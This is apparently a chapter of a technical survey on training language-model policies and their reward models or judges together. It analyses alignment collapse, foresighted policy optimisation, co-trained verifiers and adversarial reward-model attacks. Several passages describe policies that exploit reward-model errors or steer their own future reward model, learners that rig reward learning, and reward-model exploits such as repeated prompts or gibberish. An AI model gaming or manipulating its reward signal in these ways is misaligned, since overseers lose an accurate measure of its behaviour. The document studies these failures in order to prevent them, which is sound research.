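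$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\langle \bar g,\,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

An ordinary policy gradient has the reward r(x, y) in place of the inner product. Adding the two shows that a leading policy follows the ordinary update rule with a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\,\mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$$

The second term is a bonus for each answer, which is positive if training on that answer would raise the policy's average score and negative if training on it would lower the score. Gauthier and colleagues derive a similar bonus for reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons.

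### A reward model too simple for the truth

A case with two answers shows what the missing bonus can cost. Suppose the reward model gives each answer the score r = wf, where f is a fixed feature, such as how confident the answer sounds, and w is the only parameter. Answer A has f = 1 and a true value of 1. Answer B has f = 2 and a true value of 0.5. The labels are correct. If the policy writes B with probability p and A otherwise, retraining minimises (1 − p)(w − 1)² + p(2w − 0.5)², which gives

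$$w=\frac{1}{1+3p}$$

If the policy starts by writing only A, then w = 1, and the reward model scores A correctly at 1 but overestimates B, which it has no labels for, at 2. A short-sighted policy switches to B. Retraining cuts w to 0.25, which corrects B's score to 0.5 but also lowers A's to 0.25. B still scores higher, as it does for every positive w, so the policy keeps writing B. The pair is at an equilibrium with half the attainable value, even though the reward model perfectly predicts every label it receives. More labels for B can't help, and neither can pooling them with the old labels for A, which would only keep w above 0.25.

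A policy that foresees retraining maximises its average score under the next reward model:

$$F(p) = (1-p)w+2pw=\frac{1+p}{1+3p}$$

This falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 1, so the foresighted policy stays with A. The bonus is (1 + p)(U − wf)f/(1 + 3p), where U is the answer's label. The table compares the scores with and without the bonus.

| Share of B | w | Score of A | Score of B | A with bonus | B with bonus |
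|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

With the bonus, A comes out ahead in every row, including the last, where the short-sighted policy is stuck.

The choice of leader also matters, because the same two learners end on A if the policy leads and on B if the reward model does. If the reward model led and minimised its squared error, it would choose w = 0.25. The policy would then write only B, and the error would be zero. Any negative w would make the policy write A, but the error would be large.

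Gauthier and colleagues call the short-sighted outcome *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting answers reinforces those errors. The policy collapses onto one answer here, but it need not do so in general. In their own linear example, the policy's action is a list of numbers, and the true utility peaks at one action. They prove that, under conditions on the step size and the utility, a short-sighted policy never leaves the line set by the reward model's initial weights. It moves along that line and settles past the best point on it.

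Foresight can correct for even a very crude reward model. Suppose the reward model includes an adjustable constant and trains to completion on the policy's answers by unpenalised squared error. Its average error must then be zero, since otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the loss. The policy's average score equals its average label, and F(θ) is simply the average label minus the KL penalty. A foresighted policy therefore optimises the labels themselves, however poorly the reward model represents them. (The example has no constant, so there the two averages agree only at p = 0 and p = 1.)

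### Foresighted policy optimisation

The exact bonus requires inverting H, which has a row and a column for each of the reward model's parameters. *Foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), the method that Gauthier and colleagues propose, replaces H with the identity matrix and the average gradient ḡ with the gradient for the answer in question. For squared error, the training reward becomes

$$r_\phi(x,y)-\gamma\,\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\|^2$$

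where γ sets the strength of the correction. An overrated answer loses reward and an underrated one gains it, by more if the answer strongly affects the reward model's parameters. In the example above, any γ greater than 1/3 moves the policy to A from any starting mix.

This *relaxed* version needs the true utility U of each answer, which developers rarely have. A second version, *lookahead*, estimates the correction from the reward model's last update. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the answer was probably overrated, so the method uses r_t(x, y) − r_{t−1}(x, y) as the bonus. With γ = 1, this is the forecast used in optimistic updates, applied to the reward model's scores.

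Like optimistic updates, lookahead leaves the equilibria of ordinary training in place, including the bad one in the example, because the bonus disappears once the reward model stops changing. In that example, a lookahead policy that changes slowly still ends on B. If the policy switches completely in each round and γ exceeds 1/3, it alternates between A and B forever, because each round's change in w makes the other answer look better. Lookahead may still improve a run by changing its path.

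### What the experiments found

In the first of two main experiments, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true utility was a sharp peak with a maximum of 10. The reward model was a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, it trained on the 50 most recent samples, 5 of which were new. The ordinary policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away from it. The relaxed FPO policy converged close to the peak, and the results were similar across five random seeds. The correction in relaxed FPO used the true utility, so the experiment tests the idea under ideal conditions.

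Two simpler changes also helped the ordinary policy. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all past samples let the policy approach the peak even with the small network, but enlarging the store from 1 sample to 500 had no consistent effect. Alignment collapse is therefore mainly a danger when the reward model can't represent the true utility or forgets what it has learned. A developer who can train a larger reward model and store the full history has reason to try those changes before adding a steering term.

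The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, as the policy. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens to one prompt. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest reward, while FPO added its correction before selecting. The policy then trained on the selected answer, and the reward model learned from a comparison of that answer with a reference answer. Only the reward model's final layer was trainable. A frozen copy of the original Llama model, which Gauthier and colleagues call the oracle, supplied the preferences in place of people.

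Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

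The 63.2% overstates what foresight alone achieved. Relaxed FPO queried the oracle about all eight candidates before selecting one, while ordinary training used the oracle only to label the selected answer for the reward model. The policy trained with relaxed FPO received much more information about the preferences it was supposed to satisfy. The oracle also scored an answer by how probable its tokens were under the original Llama model, from which the policy was trained. Correcting towards those scores may have helped partly by keeping the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. Comparing both policies with the untrained model would help separate these explanations.

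Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because it selected answers without the oracle, although the oracle still labelled the reward model's training data. Its estimates of the reward model's errors had the right sign about 93% of the time, and it changed the selected answer in 45% of iterations. But its win rate was only 52.5%, counting each tie as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Both tests account only for variation between questions. Each method had only one training run, so another run with a different random seed might reverse the result.

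The judge's instructions may also have favoured caution, since they told it to punish confident falsehoods but didn't mention unhelpful refusals. In about half of the ten published examples, the relaxed FPO policy declined to answer or said it had no information. One of these questions was whether any common vaccine permanently changes DNA, which the ordinary policy answered correctly. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed near 49% for all three policies.

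The theory also relies on the reward model's loss being strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. This guarantees a single best response that changes smoothly with the policy. In the small-network experiment, Gauthier and colleagues checked H at 81 points during training and found a negative eigenvalue each time, so the assumption failed at all of them. The corrections with and without the matrix inverse still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. That supports replacing H with the identity matrix, but it doesn't show that either correction predicts how the reward model responds to retraining, since the formula for that response relies on the failed assumption. Shen and colleagues face a similar problem when the policy is the follower, because reinforcement learning objectives aren't convex either.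 They instead add a penalty to the leader's objective when the follower falls short of its optimum, so they don't need to differentiate the best response.

### When the labels can be fooled

Foresight brings the policy closer to what the labels reward, so it helps only if the labels are right. Change answer B so that f = 0.9 and its true value is 0, but labellers give it 3, perhaps because it makes a false claim convincingly. Answer A still has f = 1, a true value of 1 and a correct label. Retraining now gives

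$$w=\frac{1+1.7p}{1-0.19p}$$

A scores higher than B for every positive w, so the short-sighted policy stays with A and earns a true value of 1. A foresighted policy maximises

$$F(p)=(1-0.1p)\,\frac{1+1.7p}{1-0.19p}$$

which rises steadily from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1. The policy moves entirely to B, and its true value falls to 0. At that point w is 3.33, so A would score 3.33 under the current reward model, compared with 3 for B. The policy gives up reward in the present because writing B keeps the next reward model generous. If it switched back to A, retraining would return w to 1.

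The approximation in relaxed FPO doesn't prevent this. If it uses the labels as its measure of utility, any γ above 1/7 moves the policy to B from any starting mix. In the earlier example, a policy that starts with A needs a γ above 1/6 to stay with A, so any γ large enough to prevent the first failure also causes the second.

The short-sighted policy is safe here only because the reward model is too simple to learn B's label. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would score B at 3 after training on a single label for it, and the short-sighted policy would switch to B. In the earlier example, this reward model would score A at 1 and B at 0.5, and the short-sighted policy would correctly choose A. Extra capacity in the reward model therefore has similar benefits to foresight in the policy, and the same weakness.

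One possible safeguard is to plan for wrong labels. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) modifies SAIL's objective to optimise against the worst labeller within a chosen distance of the assumed one. This suits limited errors, but covering a labeller who rates a worthless answer at three times the value of a good one would probably require a distance so large that the labels provided little guidance.

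### Incentives to influence one's own reward

Warnings about learners that gain by shifting their own targets predate FPO. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. It calls an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

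In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable at the next step, which reduces later errors. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this effect. They often did when the researchers kept the same loss function but added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst of several parallel learners with copies of the best.

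Ordinary policy updates hide the incentive to influence the next reward model. Developers reveal it deliberately when they use full foresight, but they could also reveal it by accident. Suppose they run several copies of the fooled-label example, each with its own reward model, and keep the policy with the highest score after retraining. A policy that writes B 10% of the time scores 1.18, while one that writes only A scores 1.00. Selection therefore favours B, even though no individual update includes a steering term. Choosing hyperparameters or checkpoints by their scores after retraining could have the same effect.

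To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. Similarly, one could score each policy with a reward model trained on another policy's answers. This would select the policy that writes only A in the fooled-label example. But in the earlier example with correct labels, the swap would also remove the useful correction and so favour the policy that writes more of B. Rotation worked in Krueger and colleagues' simple tests but not in their simulation of a content recommender, so it isn't a reliable fix even where hiding the incentive is desirable.

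Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analysed agents that learn a reward function and optimise it at the same time. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn, refuse to learn, or take actions that are worse under every reward function it considers possible. The paper mentions an algorithm that was nominally asking a user for a secret password but had an incentive to reveal it, because the algorithm indirectly earned reward when the user entered the password correctly.

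Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that would prevent steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions don't change the reward function it ends up with on average. A process is *uninfluenceable* if it works by learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions can't alter. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

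Retraining fails both conditions in the two examples. The policy's choice of answers can move w anywhere between 0.25 and 1 in the first and between 1 and 3.33 in the second, although the labels for A and B never change. The parameter w is therefore a compromise that depends on which answers the policy submits, rather than an estimate of a fixed fact. Training the reward model only on answers from a fixed set of other policies would remove this influence but would also bring back the unfamiliar answers that make retraining necessary.

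## Training the judge during the same run

When developers retrain a judge only between rounds, the policy can exploit a flaw in it for thousands of steps before the next correction. Updating the judge every few policy steps shortens that interval but leaves no time for people to label answers, so most of these systems take their labels from a program that compares the policy's result with a reference answer. If such a run stays stable, the alternating updates may be keeping the policy and judge in balance, or the labels alone may be keeping the judge from drifting. A developer who wants to use the method where labels are scarce needs to know which explanation is correct.

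### Cooper, step by step

The judge in Hong and colleagues' method, Cooper, starts as a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier trained on 58,700 labelled answers to maths problems. It reads a problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and estimates the probability that the policy's answer is correct. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem in a batch.
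2. The judge scores every answer.
3. Each score, minus the mean of its group of 16 and divided by the group's standard deviation, becomes the answer's *advantage*. This is the scoring rule of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method.
4. The rule-based checker, Math-Verify, picks out a correct answer for the assistant model to rewrite into a wrong one. If the checker still accepts the rewrite, the assistant tries again.
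5. The policy updates on the advantages, and then the judge updates on the pairs.

The rewriting step exists because the checker rejects many correct answers but accepts few wrong ones. In a test on 1,098 answers, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct, but 204 of the 738 it rejected were also correct. Accepted answers can therefore reliably serve as good examples, but rejected answers are too often correct to serve as bad ones.

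This choice keeps the policy's own wrong answers out of the judge's training data, so no label directly corrects the judge when it rates one of them too highly. If none of the 16 answers passes the checker, the judge isn't trained on that problem at all, so it gets the fewest corrections on the problems where the policy fails most.

Joint training still made a large difference. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests.

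| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker only | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Judge updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The 29.2% is the mean of the five published scores. Hong and colleagues report 38.9%, which doesn't match those scores.) The reward rose to nearly 1 around step 120 with the frozen judge, as accuracy collapsed, but stayed around 0.5 with the updated judge.

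The middle row suggests that the checker's labels account for most of the stability and the final score. A policy rewarded by the checker alone was just as stable and finished within about half a point of the jointly trained one. The KL penalty is an unlikely explanation for the stability, because the published algorithm resets the reference policy to the current policy at every iteration, so the penalty slows each update but never pulls the policy back towards its starting point. Updating the judge equally often without the checker's labels would show whether frequent updates help by themselves. Hong and colleagues' ablation instead rounds the judge's scores to 0 or 1, which barely changes the result.

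The judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout. That rules out general deterioration, but a fixed benchmark doesn't measure how well the judge scored the policy's latest answers.

### Judges that mark each step

*RL Tango* (2025) trains a separate verifier that marks each step of a solution as correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole. The verifier earns reward when its verdict matches a rule-based check of the final answer. Nobody labels the individual steps. The policy's advantage combines the rule-based check with the verifier's marks:

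$$\hat A = (1-\alpha)\,\hat A_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\hat A_{\text{step}}$$

The verifier gets 40 warm-up updates, then one update for every three policy updates. After 200 policy updates, the policy averaged 46.1% on five maths tests, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on the rule-based check alone.

In that run, α started at 0.1 and decayed towards 0.001, so by the end the training was very close to ordinary training on a fixed reward. The verifier seems to have helped the policy learn faster early on, but the rule-based check is enough to explain why the run settled.

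The frozen-verifier test used a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words, with 1.5-billion-parameter models. Joint training produced the best policy. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 steps and finished below a policy trained with no verifier. But the frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, so its inaccuracy may explain the poor result as much as its being frozen. Freezing the verifier at the end of joint training and then training a new policy against it would separate the two effects.

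*RL Tango* also shows that correct labels don't guarantee a useful judge. Early in training most solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to call every solution incorrect, which earns 90% of the available reward if nine solutions in ten are wrong. *RL Tango* addressed this by weighting each solution by the inverse square root of the number of solutions in its class. At nine to one, a correct solution counts three times as much as a wrong one, although the wrong ones still carry three quarters of the total weight.

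A collapsed verifier can also push the policy in an arbitrary direction. Each step of a K-step solution earns 1/K if the verifier marks it correct and −1/K if not. This scaling is meant to remove the preference for longer or shorter solutions. Suppose the verifier marks every step incorrect, and the policy has written one solution with four steps and one with eight. The average reward over all 12 steps is −1/6. Subtracting that average from each step's reward gives the four-step solution a total of −1/3 and the eight-step solution a total of +1/3, so the policy learns to write more steps.

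*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the imbalance by changing the tasks. The paper proves that one class dominates the judge's training when the policy almost always fails or succeeds. A language model therefore uses the judge's comments to rewrite tasks that the policy completes less than 20% or more than 80% of the time.

Their judge is a separate model that votes three times on every step the policy takes, with S = 1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one. The outside label is O, which is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. Step i gets the reward

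$$R_i = O + \frac{\lambda}{3}\,(S_{i1}+S_{i2}+S_{i3})$$

The policy trains on R_i, and the judge's vote j earns R_i × S_ij, so a vote is rewarded if it agrees with a mixture of the outcome and the judge's other votes. Both models update at every step. In a text-based household game, the policy completed 51.1% of tasks with a frozen judge, 55.6% with a jointly trained one, and 60.2% when the task rewriting was added to joint training. On computer-use tasks, the corresponding figures were 48.3%, 49.6% and 52.1%.

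The weight λ determines whether the votes can outweigh the label. At λ = 1, the default, three unanimous votes can only cancel the label. At λ = 4, a two-to-one majority contributes 4/3, which outweighs it. Wang and colleagues varied λ in the judge's reward but kept it at 1 in the policy's.

| λ in the judge's reward | What decides the sign of R | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy in predicting outcomes |
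|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | The outcome | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | The outcome, with ties if the votes are unanimous | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| 4 | The judge's own majority | 57.4% | 60.2% |

The judge in the last row learned to give consistent verdicts even when the outcome contradicted them. It did not collapse over 100 training steps. By the end, its marks on individual steps matched a stronger model's verdicts more closely than any other judge's did, but it was the least accurate at predicting outcomes.

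These differences may be partly noise. The published algorithm standardises each judge's three vote rewards, which cancels the size of R and leaves only its sign. The settings 1/4 and 1 should therefore train the judge identically, but their accuracy on steps differs by 3.7 points. Either chance produced that gap or the code differs from the published algorithm.

### One set of weights for both roles

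In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) train a single model to answer questions and to grade answers. A rule-based check marks the model's answers, which are then used in training tasks where the model decides whether an answer is right, picks the better of two, or corrects a wrong one.

In Liu and colleagues' runs, the policy's reward always comes from the rule-based check. They describe a feedback loop in which better grading improves the policy's training signal, but the grading affects the policy only through the shared weights. A lenient grader can't reward the policy for wrong answers, so the stability of these runs provides no evidence about systems in which it could.

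The grading practice made the model better at checking its own work. When the original 7-billion-parameter model reviewed and revised its answers, its average on seven visual maths tests fell from 49.1% to 39.9%. After ordinary reinforcement learning, reviewing raised the average from 55.2% to 56.6%. The SPARK model reached 58.8%.

In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a model partly on its own grades. Each training batch mixes three kinds of data. Reasoning problems come with reference answers. Open-ended instructions have none, so the model writes several answers, scores them all in one pass, and uses those scores as rewards. The third kind consists of answers that people or other models have already ranked. The model learns to score by rating these answers, and its reward is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs it orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

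Every batch therefore includes outside labels, but only for answers from a fixed dataset. If the policy finds a new way to get high scores from itself, no label in the batch covers it. Kendall's τ also leaves the spacing of the scores unsupervised, because it depends only on their order. Scores of 10, 9 and 1 get the same τ as 10, 2 and 1. When the model gives such scores to its own answers, the middle answer is 2.3 points above the group's average in the first case, so training makes it more likely, and 2.3 points below in the second, so training makes it less likely.

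The unified model, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 for a policy trained against a separate, frozen reward model. It also scored slightly higher than that reward model on RewardBench, a test of reward models (85.2 against 83.6). These gains combine the effects of a changing judge, shared weights and mixed data. Freezing a copy of the model as the judge halfway through the run would help isolate the effect of the changing judge.

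| System | What the judge learns from | Outside labels | Weights | Judge updates | Joint training compared with a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A correct answer and a wrong rewrite of it | Reference answers | Separate | After every policy update | 58.0% against 29.2% in maths |
| *RL Tango* | Whether its verdict matches the checker's | Reference answers | Separate | Once per three policy updates | Better on a letter-joining task |
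| Wang and colleagues | Task outcomes and its own votes | Task outcomes | Separate | At every step | 55.6% against 51.1% in a text game |
| Liu and colleagues | Grading exercises made from the policy's answers | Reference answers | Shared | Alongside the policy | No comparison, since the judge sets no reward |
| Lu and colleagues | Ranked answers from a fixed dataset | Preference rankings and reference answers | Shared | In the same batches | 44.8 against 42.2 on AlpacaEval |

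DeepSeek went further in reducing reliance on outside labels. Its 2025 report on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs, describes a verifier that first learned from proofs graded by human experts. Another grader checked whether the faults the verifier named were real. The verifier and the proof writer then improved in alternating rounds, and in the last rounds repeated automatic verification replaced the experts' grades. If all the repeated checks made the same error, that error would become a training label for the next verifier.

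*EvoRS* (2026) also changes the structure of the reward. Its reward system is a graph of scoring criteria and rules for combining them. Every N policy updates, the method uses the policy's recent answers and the scores from each part of the graph to decide whether to change the graph. An AI agent proposes new versions but does not score answers.

### Judges that train against an opponent

In the systems above, the policy and judge can both succeed. Other methods train them against each other, as in a GAN, and so may show the same rotation that GANs do.

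Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), introduced in 2024, was an early method for training a language model and its judge in the same run. It starts with prompts and human-written answers. In each round, the current model answers the same prompts, and the next model learns to score the human answer above the current model's. The score is DPO's implicit reward, with the previous model as the reference, so the policy serves as its own judge. Training has nothing left to correct once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones.

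*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy and an explicit critic together by reinforcement learning throughout the run. The critic is trained to pick out the expert's answer when shown it alongside the policy's, and the policy is trained to write answers that the critic mistakes for the expert's. The only outside label is whether the expert or the policy wrote an answer, which limits what the policy can learn. If its answers became recognisably better than the experts', the critic could tell them apart, and training would pull the policy back towards the experts' level.

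Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an adversary whose only purpose is to find answers that a reward model overrates. The method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model R₂ as a check on the target R₁. If an answer scores above the original policy's average under R₁, the adversary earns

$$R_{adv} = R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

with λ around 10. Answers below that average earn much less. The adversary therefore looks for answers that R₁ likes and R₂ strongly dislikes. It soon found some in leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. Human annotators confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model.

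About 1,000 of these answers are then added to the original human comparisons, each as the loser against an ordinary answer, and a new reward model is trained from scratch. After two rounds the adversary could no longer find successful attacks, so training stopped. An ordinary policy trained against the resulting reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with standard RLHF. In a simulation that used a larger reward model as the ground truth, peak quality rose only slightly. The main benefit was that overoptimisation began later, but the method required three times as much computation.

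The adversary and judge no longer train together once the ordinary policy starts training. The final reward model is frozen by then, so the policy can't influence it, and it can't be updated to fix flaws that the adversary missed. The new pairs also have no outside labels, since an answer is treated as bad because R₂ scores it low. Bukharin and colleagues found this reasonable for extreme cases. Disagreement between the models had a correlation of −0.70 with true quality on the adversary's answers, but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. If both reward models overrate the same kind of answer, the adversary isn't rewarded for finding it, and its failure to find attacks would look like robustness.

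### Errors designed to fool a step-by-step judge

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and is trained to introduce an error that the reward model fails to detect. A separate program supplies the labels, determining whether the new step is wrong by comparing it with the original through algebra, numerical tests and checks on units and symbols.

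| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator earns | Reward model earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | 1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
| Still correct | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the reward model take turns training, each for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen. Half of the reward model's data is correct steps from the worked solutions, and the other half comes from current and past generators. In one example about rolling dice, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. By step 3,000 it did every calculation correctly but took a plain average of two probabilities when it should have weighted them.

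The finished reward model then guided other language models as they solved problems. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest reward model trained on static data, but their published scores for four solvers on five tests give an average gain of 2.3 points. ReST-MCTS matched or beat the new model on the test closest to the training data, while the new model led on most of the others.

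### Replaying past opponents

Juneja and colleagues include past generators when training the reward model so that it doesn't forget what it learned from them. Pooling comparisons across rounds serves a similar purpose when developers retrain a reward model in rounds. The complete version of this idea is *fictitious play*, long studied in game theory, in which each player gives a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Juneja and colleagues use past opponents only for the reward model. Their generator always trains against the current reward model, and neither player trains to a best response.

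That second difference can matter, because old data also delays the judge's response. In the earlier model of answer length and a length bonus, the damped spiral with k = m = 0.1 and bc = −1 shrinks to 53% of its size each cycle. If half of the judge's training signal instead comes from past answers with an average age of one unit of time, the swings grow by about 27% per cycle, because the judge is still correcting for lengths that the policy no longer produces. If the judge trained to completion on the same mixture before every policy step, the pair would settle.

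This judge has only one adjustable number, so fitting the old examples interferes with fitting the new ones. A large reward model can learn to recognise many kinds of error separately, so replay may cause it little delay. Juneja and colleagues did not run an ablation without the replayed data, so its effect in their system is unknown.

### The convergence proof

Juneja and colleagues also state a theorem that their game converges exponentially to a unique Nash equilibrium under optimistic updates, but the proof in their appendix assumes monotonicity instead of deriving it. Optimistic updates do converge exponentially in smooth, strongly monotone games. They argue that their game is strongly monotone because a KL penalty and an entropy bonus make each player's objective strongly concave in its own policy, but strong concavity for each player does not make the joint game monotone.

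A game with two numbers shows the gap. One player controls x, the other controls y, and each maximises its own objective:

$$u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy, \qquad u_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + 2xy$$

The second derivative of u₁ in x is −1, and so is that of u₂ in y. Both objectives are therefore strongly concave in the player's own variable. Juneja and colleagues' operator F is the joint update field with its sign reversed:

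$$F(x,y) = \begin{pmatrix} x-2y \\ y-2x \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

For a symmetric matrix like this one, strong monotonicity requires every eigenvalue to be positive, but the eigenvalues here are 3 and −1. The −1 belongs to the direction x = y, along which x and y move away from equilibrium together, as answer length and the length bonus did earlier. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if x and y both start at 0.01, they reach 1 after 4.6 units of time and keep growing. With a step size of 0.1, ordinary updates multiply the distance from equilibrium by 1.10 per step, and optimistic updates multiply it by about 1.11.

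The missing condition concerns how the players affect each other. Let each objective have curvature −τ in its player's own variable, and let a and b be the mixed second derivatives of u₁ and u₂. The smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of F's matrix is then

$$\tau - \frac{|a+b|}{2}$$

In a zero-sum game, b = −a, so any positive τ is enough. This is why the KL penalty works in Munos and colleagues' contests between policies. In the counterexample, a = b = 2, so τ would have to exceed 2. Juneja and colleagues stress that their game is general-sum, and they set both regularisation coefficients to 0.01 in a game with payoffs of size 1.

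A different argument supports part of their conclusion. Suppose the generator always writes a wrong step, and let P be the probability that the reward model labels it correct. The generator's expected payoff is P and the reward model's is 1 − 2P. Halving the reward model's objective, which has the same effect as halving its learning rate, changes its payoff to ½ − P. The two payoffs then add up to ½, a constant, and regularisation makes the game strongly monotone. The argument fails when the generator leaves some steps correct, because its payoff is then −1 whatever the reward model outputs. The generator has a strong incentive to avoid that payoff, so the argument may still describe most of the later training.

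Even the repaired argument applies to players that adjust probabilities directly, but these players adjust network weights. It also assumes exact gradients and simultaneous updates, while these players learn from samples and take turns, with five steps each. While one player is frozen, the other player's gradient changes only because of its own movement, so the optimistic correction can't anticipate the opponent. Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

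Their ablations nevertheless suggest that the update rule matters. The table gives average accuracy on three tests with GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 80.4% |
| Without optimistic updates | 78.7% |
| Without either | 77.9% |
| ReST-MCTS, trained on static data | 81.3% |

All four adversarial versions used the same program to label their steps, but only the full method beat the static baseline, so outside labels alone don't explain its advantage. Final scores can't show whether optimism helped by suppressing rotation. That would require testing saved reward models against generators from earlier and later in the same run, to see whether the reward model began to miss errors it had once learned to catch.

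## Rewarding a policy for agreeing with itself

Many problems have no reference answer and no program that can check the result. For these, developers can compute the reward from the policy's own output. This often works about as well as true labels early in training but usually fails later, even though one theorem seems to guarantee success.

### Votes and confidence

The best-known reward of this kind is the majority-vote reward described earlier, which comes from *TTRL* (2025). In that paper, Zuo et al. trained models on test questions without their answers and called this test-time reinforcement learning. Voting requires short final answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards avoid this requirement by using the probabilities the policy assigns to tokens as it writes. He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards and tuned each separately. In the table, π_t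 is the policy's distribution over the t-th token, and U is the uniform distribution over all tokens.

| Reward | How it is computed | Result of long training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 for matching the most common final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average of D_KL(U‖π_t) over the response | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of π_t | Repetitive text |
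| Average log-probability | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | Product of the tokens' probabilities | Very short answers |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token response has probability 0.35 and a 100-token response has probability 0.00003, so multiplying token probabilities favours shorter responses. Averaging the log-probabilities removes that bias but favours padding. Adding 900 repeated tokens with probability 0.99 to the 100-token response raises its average log-probability from −0.105 to −0.020.

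### What a round of voting does to the odds

He and colleagues work out the effect of majority voting from the closed form for KL-penalised training, using the current policy π_k as the reference. The reward is 1 or 0, so a fully optimised round multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by exp(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. Let p_k be the total probability of responses that give the majority answer. The rescaling cancels in the odds, which gives

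$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

The table starts from a majority answer with a 40% share and a runner-up with 35%, at β = 1.

| Round | Majority answer | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Single-answer accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if the majority answer is right, and falls from 35% to 4% if the runner-up is right. The result of the vote is the same before and after training. Training therefore moves single-answer accuracy towards the accuracy of the original vote, which is a gain for a model whose votes are more accurate than its individual answers.

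The calculation also resets the reference policy in every round. With a fixed reference and β = 1, the best share for the majority answer would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted. Penalties used in practice are usually far too weak to hold the share that low.

A theorem by He and colleagues covers a policy that makes one update per round instead of optimising fully. They assume that every update raises the probability of the most common answer. They also assume that this answer never changes, which they say holds if the policy answers each question enough times. They conclude that the answer's probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining gap multiplied by exp(−1/β) each round.

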